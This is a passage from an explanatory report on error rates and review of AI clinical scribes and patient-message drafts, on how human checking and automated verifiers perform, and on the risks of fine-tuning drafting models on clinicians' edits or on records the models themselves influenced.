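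The AI scribes had no access to patient records and made up names, sexes and dates that the records would have supplied, so the 31.3% rate is not an estimate for hospitals in general. Excluding those errors lowers the rate to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes from the same consultations, so they cannot say whether the scribes did worse than doctors would have.

Two clinicians checked samples of the results. They upheld 32 of the 33 verified errors they saw, but they also accepted all 13 of the rejected candidates mixed in among them. Fox and colleagues admit that they cannot tell from this whether the listed errors were real or the clinicians would have agreed with anything they were shown.

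### How the reviewing standard sets the error rate

An experiment in the same study should change how people read every figure above. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with their 1,295 candidate errors, and had the stricter of the two models judge them again with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, while the lenient one was to uphold it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

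| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The jump from 9.3% to 79.0% is so large because most candidate errors are matters of judgement. If a scribe files a symptom under the wrong heading, a strict reviewer can reject the candidate error because the fact is in the note, while a lenient one would want it moved. In this sample, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of such candidates and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Wrong doses are less open to dispute than omissions, because someone can nearly always argue that a missing fact did not need to be there. In the full census, the panel upheld 32.2% of candidates about doses and measurements but only 6.1% of those about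 omissions.

A vendor could truthfully report that either 28% or 97% of the same 115 notes contain an error. NHS England requires organisations to obtain a supplier's error rate before adopting a scribe, according to Fox and colleagues, but it doesn't supply a standard for calculating one. An error rate is more informative when compared with another rate from the same reviewers. In one vendor's study, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits, a difference of 11 points. Even comparisons can depend on the standard used, however, and two of the three scribes in the census swapped ranks when the standard changed.

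### Signed notes before and after checking

The best evidence that checking works comes from an older technology, speech recognition for dictation. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated at two American health systems. Software transcribed the notes, professional transcriptionists corrected the text, and the doctors reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcripts from the audio and counted the clinically significant errors left at each stage.

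| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the drop from 63.6% to 7.8% as proof that human review makes a meaningful difference, and it does. But the transcriptionists, whose whole job was correcting such text, removed 91% of the errors, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. The errors left for the doctors were presumably the hardest ones, so this comparison may underestimate the doctors' ability. Still, with a modern AI scribe there is no transcriptionist, and the doctor has to do both jobs.

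Errors in old speech recognition were also easier to notice because they were often nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 days". AI scribes still make such errors sometimes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, by doctors who use a scribe in Dutch, reports that the heart drug nebivolol became "patient reports no fun", and that the doctors caught a cardiology draft advising a patient to continue chemotherapy. An invented drug or date that looks ordinary is harder to notice.

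### Planted errors in patient messages

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients so they could measure how many errors reviewers caught. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician caught all four.

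Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and 15 of the 20 physicians did not correct the error. Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty message unedited. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy.

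A recall of about one third is much worse than the 60% in the invented hospital at the start. If the UC Davis physicians had caught errors at the same rate, around 270 of their roughly 400 serious errors would have ended up in signed notes. They probably did better, because they were reading about patients they had just seen, while Biro's physicians were replying to fictional ones with nothing at stake. The simulation also had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused; a hurried doctor writing from scratch might also have missed the ketoacidosis.

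Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* and found that clinicians in several live pilots used 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one pilot, they used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Ignoring a draft is also an expert correction, because it removes every error in the draft. But clinicians complained about tone as well as inaccuracy, so a low rate of use does not mean that they were screening drafts for dangerous errors.

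### Why a mostly reliable tool is hard to check

Biro's team suggested that the 14 good drafts may have made the physicians less alert to the four bad ones. Reviewers who repeatedly find nothing wrong reasonably learn that careful checking seldom turns up an error, which is one way automation bias develops.

The clearest experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues, and Sánchez describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The comparison includes no unaided readings, so some of that gap is the benefit of good suggestions rather than the harm of bad ones.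 Real tools are also seldom wrong 30% of the time. Even so, the most experienced radiologists, with the image in front of them, misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Studies of language models also find automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a leading model for diagnostic reasoning, even when the model was wrong. Training seems to protect people to some extent. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, a randomised simulation with 20 radiology residents, more training had a strong protective effect (an odds ratio of 0.09), though the sample was too small to estimate its size precisely.

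A better tool can be more dangerous if people check its work less carefully. In the invented hospital, clinicians miss 20 of the scribe's 50 serious errors. Suppose a new version makes only 35, but clinicians grow complacent and catch only 40% of them. Then 21 get through, and the letters are slightly worse than before. This risk comes from modest improvements, because if the new version makes fewer than 20 serious errors, patients are safer than before even if nobody reads the drafts.

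Careful checking also takes up the time that the draft was supposed to save. In a small pilot with three physicians and 24 cases, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found that AI drafts were about as good as the physicians' own reports, but review took no less time because the physicians still had to verify everything. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which concluded that fixing a message can take longer than writing one. A hospital that saves a lot of time on review should therefore find out what its doctors have stopped checking.

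### Why omissions are harder to see

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the doctor has to remember the visit and work out what the note should contain to notice that something is missing. Memory fades quickly, and the doctors in Zhou's study took a median of 23 hours to sign a note once it came back to them. In one of those notes, the doctor had dictated oxycodone every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which changed an occasional dose to a regular one, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put the words back.

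An AI draft may leave out a question that the clinician needs to ask. In one example from the Dartmouth study, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet. The physician deleted that and asked whether she might be pregnant. A reader who checked only the draft's statements would have sent it, because none of them was obviously false.

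AI reviewers also tend to miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the good one, where guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes hardly helped. Omissions were harder to catch when the notes repeated information, as they did for about a third of the facts in the good notes. When a fact was missing from the section where a colleague would look for it, a mention elsewhere made the note seem complete.

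Human reviewers may also do worse on omissions than on factual errors, but this is less certain than people tend to assume. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's study caught both at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. The study planted only four errors, so this is thin evidence, but it is a measurement, while the case that reviewers do worse on omissions rests mostly on an argument about how reading works. Doctors in a hurry may be poor at catching both.

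### Aids to review

Some products could link each sentence of a note to the moment in the recording that supports it, so that a doctor can check a doubtful claim with one click. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports the closest test, in which links to medical papers cut the time needed to verify a system's claims about rare diseases by about 50% to 64%. Doctors who check faster may not catch more errors, though, and links to the recording stop working when the hospital deletes it.

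A lighter aid is to remind doctors that the tool can be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed a randomised trial of this for diagnosis, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. According to its Clinical Trials Finder entry, physicians get a baseline figure for the model's accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. In notes, colours would fail to flag omissions, as links do, because both can only mark sentences that are present.

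A second AI check can look for omissions by first listing the facts established in the transcript, then looking for each one in the note. This replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with specific questions that have definite answers. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method. A single-prompt version caught 36.9% of notes with an omission, and 58.9% of the critical omissions, while wrongly flagging 6.2% of good notes. A slower version with separate steps caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, but it could identify the missing fact. Neither version's settings carried over to notes from real products, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them.

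If 180 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the rate at UC Davis, the single-prompt figures imply that the check flags 66 of those 180 and 51 of the other 820. A little over half the flags are therefore right, which makes them worth a doctor's time. But 114 of the 883 unflagged notes also have an omission. The chance of an omission in an unflagged note is 13%, down only from 18%, so doctors have no reason to read these notes less carefully, though they will.

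A hospital can also check drafts before a clinician sees them. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a verifier checks each draft and the model revises it, up to a fixed number of rounds. With a small model running on the hospital's own device, raising the limit from three rounds to five cut critical hallucinations from 13 to 6 across 250 visits. The share of notes that the verifier accepted rose from 75.2% to 83.2%, but that figure is partly circular, because the model revises rejected drafts until the verifier accepts them or the limit is reached. The same verifier accepted only 32.4% of the dataset's own reference notes, so it clearly applies a different standard from the one people used to write them. The clinician then gets drafts with fewer errors, and the remaining errors are ones the verifier could not detect.

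Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a second check with clinicians. Their system, *CARE*, scores each sentence of the source for its importance and how likely the summary is to have left it out, then highlights those that score high enough on both. The team sets the two cut-offs together on documents with known errors, so that on average no more than 15% of true omissions should go unhighlighted, with 95% confidence. Meeting that limit meant highlighting 29% of the sentences in visit transcripts and 62% or more in long hospital records, where so much is highlighted that the doctor might as well read the full record.

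Three clinicians then did 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. Without it, they found 50.4% of the omissions, even though their task was to look for missing content and they spent more than 11 minutes on each review. With it, either the clinician or the software pointed out 79.0%, in the same amount of time. This headline figure includes omissions that the software highlighted but the clinician did nothing about. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. When the team had an AI model check the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by a similar amount with and without CARE, and clinicians were no more likely to edit a false sentence when CARE had flagged it.

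## Training models on clinicians' edits

When clinicians edit an AI draft and sign it, the company that supplies the scribe may be able to keep both versions. Each pair shows what the model wrote and what a professional wanted instead. The 31 physicians in the UC Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes in about two months, so a large hospital could quickly build a big training set without paying anyone to label it. But fine-tuning a model on signed notes improves it only if the clinicians changed the drafts for reasons the model can learn from.

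### What clinicians change and why

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes for 200 encounters at the University of California, Irvine, written by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties who used two commercial scribes. Eight coders divided the changes into 713 edits, each of which could have several labels. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40% of edits, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 12% involved terminology, and 7% involved tone or certainty.

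Many of the edits were small but important. One clinician changed an epilepsy drug's dose from "one pump" to 500 mg, and others turned a hospitalisation into an emergency department visit or "due to" into "likely due to". Hand surgeons replaced general descriptions with sensation scores for each finger. Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the visits and did not check whether the draft or the edit was correct.

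Clinicians also delete a lot. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted medical terms in 71,173 draft and final note sections from the same health system. The final versions had 28% fewer everyday terms and 29% fewer clinical ones. Direct swaps, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure", accounted for only about 1.2% of the deleted everyday terms. A deletion is hard to interpret because the clinician may have removed something false, something true but unimportant, or something already recorded elsewhere.

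The Irvine team asked 30 clinicians who used a scribe made by the company Abridge why they edited its drafts. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. More mentioned adding detail for their specialty (25), meeting billing, legal and evidence standards (25), or making the note shorter and more professional (26).

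Some clinicians described plain errors, such as a draft that gave the patient a spouse's transplant history. Others were writing for insurers or lawyers. A neurosurgeon made sure that notes recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers ask for this before they approve an operation. Another doctor wrote "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out, in case the diagnosis changed. An oncology clinician said that billing rules require more detail about consent than doctors naturally say aloud to patients, so the clinician has to add what the scribe never heard.

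### Right for the patient, wrong for the model

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, Johns Hopkins University and Abridge examined what a model learns from edits like these. They started with 30,000 real encounters from more than 50 specialties and looked at the part of each note that gives the diagnosis and the plan. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain an ungrounded edit, one that the model's inputs do not support.

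An AI tagger flagged 57% of the edited notes as containing ungrounded edits. One of the researchers then reviewed a random 20 of the flagged notes by hand and judged 16 of them (80%) to be true cases, which suggests that roughly 45.6% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit (0.57 × 0.80). Because the sample was small, the true share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which puts the estimate between 32% and 54%. The estimate also leaves out ungrounded edits in notes that the tagger did not flag.

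An ungrounded edit, one that the source notes don't support, can be what the patient needs. Suppose a system drafts discharge summaries from the notes in a patient's record. The laboratory phones the doctor to say that a kidney patient's potassium is high, at 5.9, and the doctor adds this to the draft because the next doctor will need it.

As a training example, the same edit pairs notes that contain no potassium result with a summary that does. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write that summary from those notes. Nothing in the notes points to 5.9, so the model can't learn where the number came from, but it can learn that summaries of kidney patients tend to include a potassium result. If doctors added one for 60 of 100 similar patients, a system that always writes the most probable next words may add one for all of the next 100, with whatever value was most common in training.

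If a nurse had recorded the 5.9 and the draft had missed it, the same edit would be a good training example, because the model could learn to look for the result. Both cases would have the same draft and the same edited version, so anyone separating good examples from bad ones also has to look at what the model was given.

### Tagging, reverting and fine-tuning

Jeong and colleagues first divide the changes into atomic edits. An atomic edit is the smallest change that has a single reason behind it. If a doctor corrects one drug's name in three places, that is one atomic edit. Correcting the name and turning the paragraph into bullet points makes two. They then classify each edit in three ways:

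- A clinical edit changes the medical content, for example by correcting a fact, adding an omission or making a claim less certain. A non-clinical edit changes only such things as format, grammar or wording.
- A clinical edit is grounded if the model's inputs support the change, and ungrounded if they do not.
- A shared edit is one that most clinicians would make, given the same draft and notes. A personal edit reflects an individual's or a local group's preferences. (The paper's term for shared is "global".)

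The method has three steps:

1. Tagging. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the draft, the edited version and all the notes that the drafting model had. It lists the atomic edits, copies the exact words before and after each one, and classifies them.
2. Reverting. GPT-5.5 undoes the unwanted edits by removing additions, restoring deletions and putting back the original wording where the clinician replaced it. It also repairs any sentences that this breaks.
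3. Fine-tuning. The drafting model trains on the patient's notes paired with the filtered summary.

The lighter of two filters reverts only ungrounded clinical edits, while the stricter one reverts personal edits as well. In an invented example, they would treat four changes to one summary like this:

| Edit | Tags | Lighter filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces "antibiotics" with "vancomycin", which the notes record | Clinical, grounded, shared | Keep | Keep |
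| Adds the potassium result from the phone call | Clinical, ungrounded, shared | Revert | Revert |
| Cuts a true sentence about old back pain | Clinical, grounded, personal | Keep | Revert |
| Turns a paragraph into bullet points | Non-clinical, personal | Keep | Revert |

Reverting an ungrounded edit is riskier when the clinician has replaced something than when they have added something. Suppose a draft contains a made-up penicillin allergy, and the doctor changes it to a sulfa allergy that the patient mentioned in person. The notes do not mention sulfa, so the filter reverts the edit and puts the made-up penicillin allergy back into the training data. Deleting the whole statement would be safer when the notes support neither version. The filter also checks only changes, so any error the clinician missed stays in the training data.

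### What happened after training

No public collection of real clinician edits exists, so the researchers simulated one with 5,821 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, the public records also used in the coding studies. Three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) drafted the part of each discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a real clinician had written for that patient, first in medical content and then in style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and, by majority vote, found all of them reasonable.

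The researchers fine-tuned each model on the raw edited summaries and on the filtered ones. The table shows results for two of the models. Overlap, on a scale of 0 to 1, measures how well the medical terms in a summary match those in the clinician's. Accuracy, converted back to its original scale of 1 to 5, measures how well the patient's notes support the summary.

| | Gemma: overlap | Gemma: accuracy | Qwen: overlap | Qwen: accuracy |
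|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| Raw edits | 0.36 | 2.1 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Lighter filter | 0.36 | 3.2 | 0.37 | 3.3 |

Training on raw edits made the models' output more like clinicians' writing but less accurate. For Llama, overlap rose from 0.29 to 0.36 and accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. Applying the lighter filter to the edits kept almost all of the gain in overlap and prevented most or all of the loss in accuracy.

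Fine-tuning on the clinicians' original summaries also raised overlap and made all three models less faithful to the notes, so the problem is not specific to editing. Even perfect summaries written from scratch would cause it, because the doctors writing them would know things that the model did not.

Another test with Qwen supports the explanation. As the researchers reverted 0%, 30%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the edits tagged as ungrounded, accuracy rose from 1.9 to 2.2, 2.4, 2.7 and 3.3. The last quarter of the edits accounted for about 44% of the improvement, so a filter that misses a quarter of the ungrounded edits could lose nearly half of its benefit. Overlap barely changed, which the researchers take to mean that ungrounded edits contribute little to it. This is partly because they removed every fact that the notes did not support from the clinicians' summaries before scoring, so a model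 could not gain overlap by reproducing such facts.

The filter looks less successful if one counts errors per summary. According to an automated check, the notes did not support 10% of the claims in Qwen's summaries before fine-tuning, 25% after training on raw edits and 12% after training on filtered ones. The average summary also grew from 109 words to 280 after training on raw edits and 220 after training on filtered ones. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the filtered model makes about 2.4 times as many unsupported claims per summary as the original, and the model trained on raw edits makes about six times as many. The filtered model may still be worth using because its longer summaries also contain more of what clinicians want, but clinicians who review its drafts have more unsupported claims to find.

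### What the experts saw

Nurse practitioners compared summaries from the original models and their fine-tuned versions for ten admissions, without knowing which was which. Three of them judged how well the notes supported each summary.

| Training data | Better than original | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Lighter filter | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Stricter filter | 5 | 1 | 4 |

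These results agree with the automated scores on the main point, that raw edits do harm. Ten admissions are too few to prove this on their own, since ten tosses of a fair coin split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. They are certainly too few to rank the filters. *Actionable Feedback* correctly describes the stricter filter as similar to or better than the original in 60% of admissions, but it was worse in the other 40%.

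The filters are only as good as the tagger, so the researchers compared its decisions with those of experts:

| Distinction | Tagger agreed with experts | Experts agreed unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24) | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 78% (117 of 150) | 63% |
| Shared or personal | 52% (13 of 25) | 64% |

The middle row is for Gemma's drafts, and the figures for the other two models are similar. The error rate on groundedness is high, at about one in five, but the filter evidently works anyway. The 52% in the last row is about the same as chance. The sample deliberately included many unusual combinations of tags, so the tagger may do better on typical edits, but nobody has shown that it can recognise a personal edit.

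This makes the stricter filter's results hard to interpret. The filter gave Qwen and Llama their best scores for faithfulness to the notes, but it also cut Qwen's average summary from 220 words to 177, and a shorter summary gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes. Reverting the same number of grounded edits at random might have worked just as well, but the study did not test this.

### How far the results carry over

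The simulated edits were much heavier than real ones. They nearly tripled the length of Qwen's drafts, whereas the physicians at UC Davis changed a median of 9% of the words. Lighter editing would give a model fewer invented facts to learn from, so a hospital that trained on its own raw edits might see a smaller loss of accuracy. But the simulated clinician compared every draft with a finished summary, while real clinicians are in a hurry and some sign drafts without changing a word.

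GPT-5.5 both made the edits and classified them, which could make the tagger look better than it would on human edits. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 for tagging and filtering instead, overlap was about the same, but accuracy reached only 2.7 for Gemma and 2.9 for Qwen, compared with 3.2 and 3.3 with GPT-5.5. Gemma's accuracy was still better than before fine-tuning, but Qwen's was clearly worse. A hospital would need to test its tagger on its own notes before relying on it.

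MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians could read, so some edits that look ungrounded may have been supported at the time. The study covers only one type of document and three small models. It measures quality mostly by comparison with what clinicians wrote, which doesn't directly measure how useful the text is to the next doctor.

### Earlier ways to learn from edits

Abridge had tried a simpler approach three years earlier. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) treated every edit as correct and trained a model on it word by word. In one of their examples, a clinician changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Training makes the model more likely to produce the words the clinician added and those the clinician kept ("patient" and "aspirin"), and less likely to produce the deleted words.

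If the model gives a word probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p* when training should encourage the word and −log(1 − *p*) when it should discourage it. For a deleted word, the penalty is 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 90% and 0.1 if the probability was 10%, so training most strongly discourages the mistakes that the model rated most probable.

Training on clinicians' edits penalizes deleted text just as strongly when the text was not a mistake. Some clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed deleted facts because they were already elsewhere in the record. A model trained on these edits would learn to omit such facts even when they appear nowhere else in a patient's record. It would also learn to write the potassium result from the phone call.

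The data came from 215 notes by ten physicians. The method scored 62.1 out of 100 for matching the medical concepts in edited notes, compared with 61.0 for ordinary training on the edited text, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Training on the edits also made the model worse at its original task until the team mixed in older examples. Yao and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that they could not tell whether a user was fixing an error or following a personal preference.

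The three methods that Misra and colleagues compared, described at the start, also rely on an assumption that clinical edits break. In their theory, a user changes response *y* into *y′* more often than the reverse if *y′* is better, in this exact proportion:

*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = *π*\*(*y′* | *x*) / *π*\*(*y* | *x*)

Here *q* is the probability that the user makes the edit, *π*\* is the ideal model, and *x* is the context that the model receives. A doctor may act on information outside *x*, such as a recent conversation with the laboratory, so the same notes and draft can call for different edits on different days.

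Their experiments also simulated two users, one who fixed everything they disliked and one who fixed only some of it each time. For summaries, training on the thorough user's edited text cut later editing from 0.95 to 0.54 of the draft's length, but training on the partial user's cut it only to 0.93. Training the model to prefer the edited version to the draft worked better for the partial user (0.83) but increased editing for the thorough one (1.08). Busy clinicians probably resemble the partial user, so a hospital that simply trains on signed notes may gain very little even if every edit is grounded.

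*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024, a different team from CliniCoCo's) describes CIPHER, a system that learns each user's preferences without changing the model. When a user edits a draft, CIPHER asks a language model to describe the preference that would explain the change, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores the description with the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. In tests on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing the user, CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of the alternatives.

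This suits personal edits because the user can read the description and change it, but it does not solve the problem of ungrounded edits. CIPHER might conclude from edits to kidney patients' summaries that the doctor prefers "a recent potassium result", and the model might then invent one. However, as with a lawyer's prompt, someone reading the stored preferences could find that instruction and delete it.

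### What personal edits contain

There is a good argument for keeping individual editing habits out of a shared model. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 Irvine clinicians by how they edited. Four changed nothing, 175 made moderate changes, and 28 rewrote heavily. The heavy editors removed an average of 142 clinical terms from each section, compared with 19 for the moderate group. If all the clinicians wrote the same number of sections, the 28 heavy editors, about one clinician in seven, would account for more than half of the clinical terms removed, and a model trained on all the edits would mostly learn their preferences.

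Specialist knowledge can be mistaken for personal taste. One subspecialist told Guo and colleagues that the drafts sounded like "an internal medicine doctor". A hand surgeon's sensation scores may be essential to other hand surgeons, but most clinicians would not add them, so the definition of a shared edit excludes them. The experts who checked the tagger's decisions were nurse practitioners with a background in general hospital medicine. A model trained on what they consider normal could keep improving at general medicine without improving at surgery.

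Edits that add caution can look like personal preference too. Changing "due to" to "likely due to" may reflect a doctor's style or fear of being sued, but it can also stop the next doctor from treating a guess as a diagnosis. In *Actionable Feedback*, Qwen and Llama gained more overlap with clinicians' summaries when edits tagged as personal stayed in the training data, so the tagger was probably discarding some useful content.

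As with local coding habits, a preference specific to one doctor or specialty could be kept as a written instruction, and only grounded, shared edits would change the model itself. Ungrounded edits are also useful. If doctors keep adding laboratory results, the drafting system probably needs access to those results. Several of the Irvine clinicians asked for scribes that could read the patient's record.

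### Who decides which edits count

In the study, GPT-5.5 selected which edits to use, based on the researchers' instructions. In a commercial product, the supplier would probably choose, since it trains the model. The clinicians who made the edits would not necessarily know which ones the supplier had used.

The definitions favor edits that clinicians agree on, but agreement shows what is normal under the current rules for payment and liability, which may not be what is best for the patient. For example, most American doctors may agree on adding a detail about severity because it supports a higher bill. If the patient mentioned the symptom, that edit is clinical, grounded and shared, so both filters keep it, and the model learns to add the detail for every patient. The tagger might also class an unusual but careful warning as personal and discard it.

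A hospital should therefore ask its supplier for the tagging instructions and a sample of both the edits the filter kept and those it reverted. Clinicians from several specialties should judge the sample, because generalists cannot tell whether a surgeon's addition is a habit or a requirement. The experts in the study often disagreed with each other, so the hospital also needs a rule for disputed edits. Leaving them out of the training data is the cautious choice, though the lost data matters most in specialties with few clinicians.

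Clinicians, like coders, could give reasons for their edits. To save time, the software could ask for a reason only when a clinician adds a fact that it cannot find in the recording or the notes, and offer a few answers, such as "test result", "patient told me" or "my own judgement".

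## Retraining on records the model has influenced

Filtering out ungrounded edits does not remove the mistakes that clinicians left uncorrected in a note. If an AI scribe adds an aspirin allergy that the patient doesn't have and the doctor signs the note, the false allergy enters the hospital's records. The next version of the model trains on those records, and anyone who tests the model against them will count the allergy as correct.

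*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model's errors can corrupt the labels later used to retrain it. Each update reinforces the errors, and the model can eventually end up predicting its own outputs instead of the truth.

### How a false alarm becomes a recorded fact

The main example in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) is a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts a death, doctors who trust it may switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The record then shows a correct prediction. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the record still shows the error, because the patient gets treatment and dies anyway.

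In their rule, *y* is the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and *ŷ* is the label in the records:

- If *y* = 1, then *ŷ* = 1.
- If *y* = 0 and the model flags the case, then *ŷ* = 1 with probability *p*, and otherwise *ŷ* = 0.
- If *y* = 0 and the model does not flag the case, then *ŷ* = 0.

So a false alarm becomes a recorded positive with probability *p*. In a document system, *p* is the chance that nobody corrects it.

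Suppose a system checks 1,000 hospital records for a diagnosis that 100 of the patients have. It flags 80 of the 100 and raises 90 false alarms. Coders reject half of the false alarms, so *p* is 0.5. The system's true precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%. But the other 45 false alarms enter the records as real diagnoses, so measured precision is 125 out of 170, or 74%. Measured recall also rises, from 80% to 86% (125 out of 145).

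The model appears to have improved because its labels have become less accurate. Nearly a third of the patients with the recorded diagnosis (45 of 145) don't have it. In general, measured precision is (*TP* + *p* × *FP*) / (*TP* + *FP*), where *TP* is the number of correct flags, *FP* is the number of false alarms, and *p* is the share of false alarms that coders accept. If coders rejected nothing, measured precision would be 100% however bad the model was.

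### Simulations on intensive-care data

Running this experiment on patients would be unethical, so Adam and colleagues simulated it with about 31,000 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public set of American intensive-care records. They trained a model on the earliest years, let its false alarms change the labels for the next period, retrained it on those labels, and repeated the process. Most of the 2022 tests used a *p* of 1, the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death.

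In one of the 2020 tests, a model trained once and never updated did worse than the same kind of model retrained every year on clean labels. But it did better than one retrained every year on corrupted labels.

A common measure, AUC (area under the curve), can miss this decline. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off. When Adam and colleagues repeatedly retrained a simple model that started with a false alarm rate of 20%, its AUC on clean test data stayed stable while the false alarm rate kept rising.

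The cut-off explains the difference. After each update, the team reset it to keep the false alarm rate at 20%, as a hospital might, but they measured that rate partly against corrupted labels. In the coding example, the true rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%, but the rate calculated from the records is 45 out of 855, or about 5%. A manager who considers 10% acceptable could therefore lower the cut-off until the recorded rate reached 10%, which would raise the true number of false alarms from 90 to about 130.

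False alarms increased more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement than when they always followed the model.

The 2022 simulations tested factors that a system's operators can control. On the intensive-care data, the cut-off that gave the best initial F1 had a false alarm rate of 19%. A stricter cut-off, with a false alarm rate of 9%, gave a better average AUC after the first few years.

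Model size mattered mainly when there were many errors. With a false alarm rate of 10%, small and large models declined by similar amounts. At 20%, the largest network declined much faster than the simplest model, although it performed better when it had enough clean data. A large model can memorise individual wrong labels, and standard techniques that discourage memorising slowed its decline considerably. The largest network Adam and colleagues tested had only four hidden layers. They did not test language models, which have far more capacity to memorise.

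Frequent retraining did no extra harm if the training set kept all the old records. If older records were discarded as new ones arrived, frequent retraining did more harm, because corrupted records became a larger share of the training set. A company that retrains every day, as PredictAP does, should therefore be careful about which old records it deletes.

### Correcting errors or raising the cut-off

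Another of the 2022 tests compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels. One model had a false alarm rate of 20%, and the simulation corrected half of its false alarms at random. The other had a stricter cut-off, which gave a false alarm rate of 10%, and received no corrections. Both added about the same number of wrong labels to the records at the first update, but the model with corrections deteriorated considerably less.

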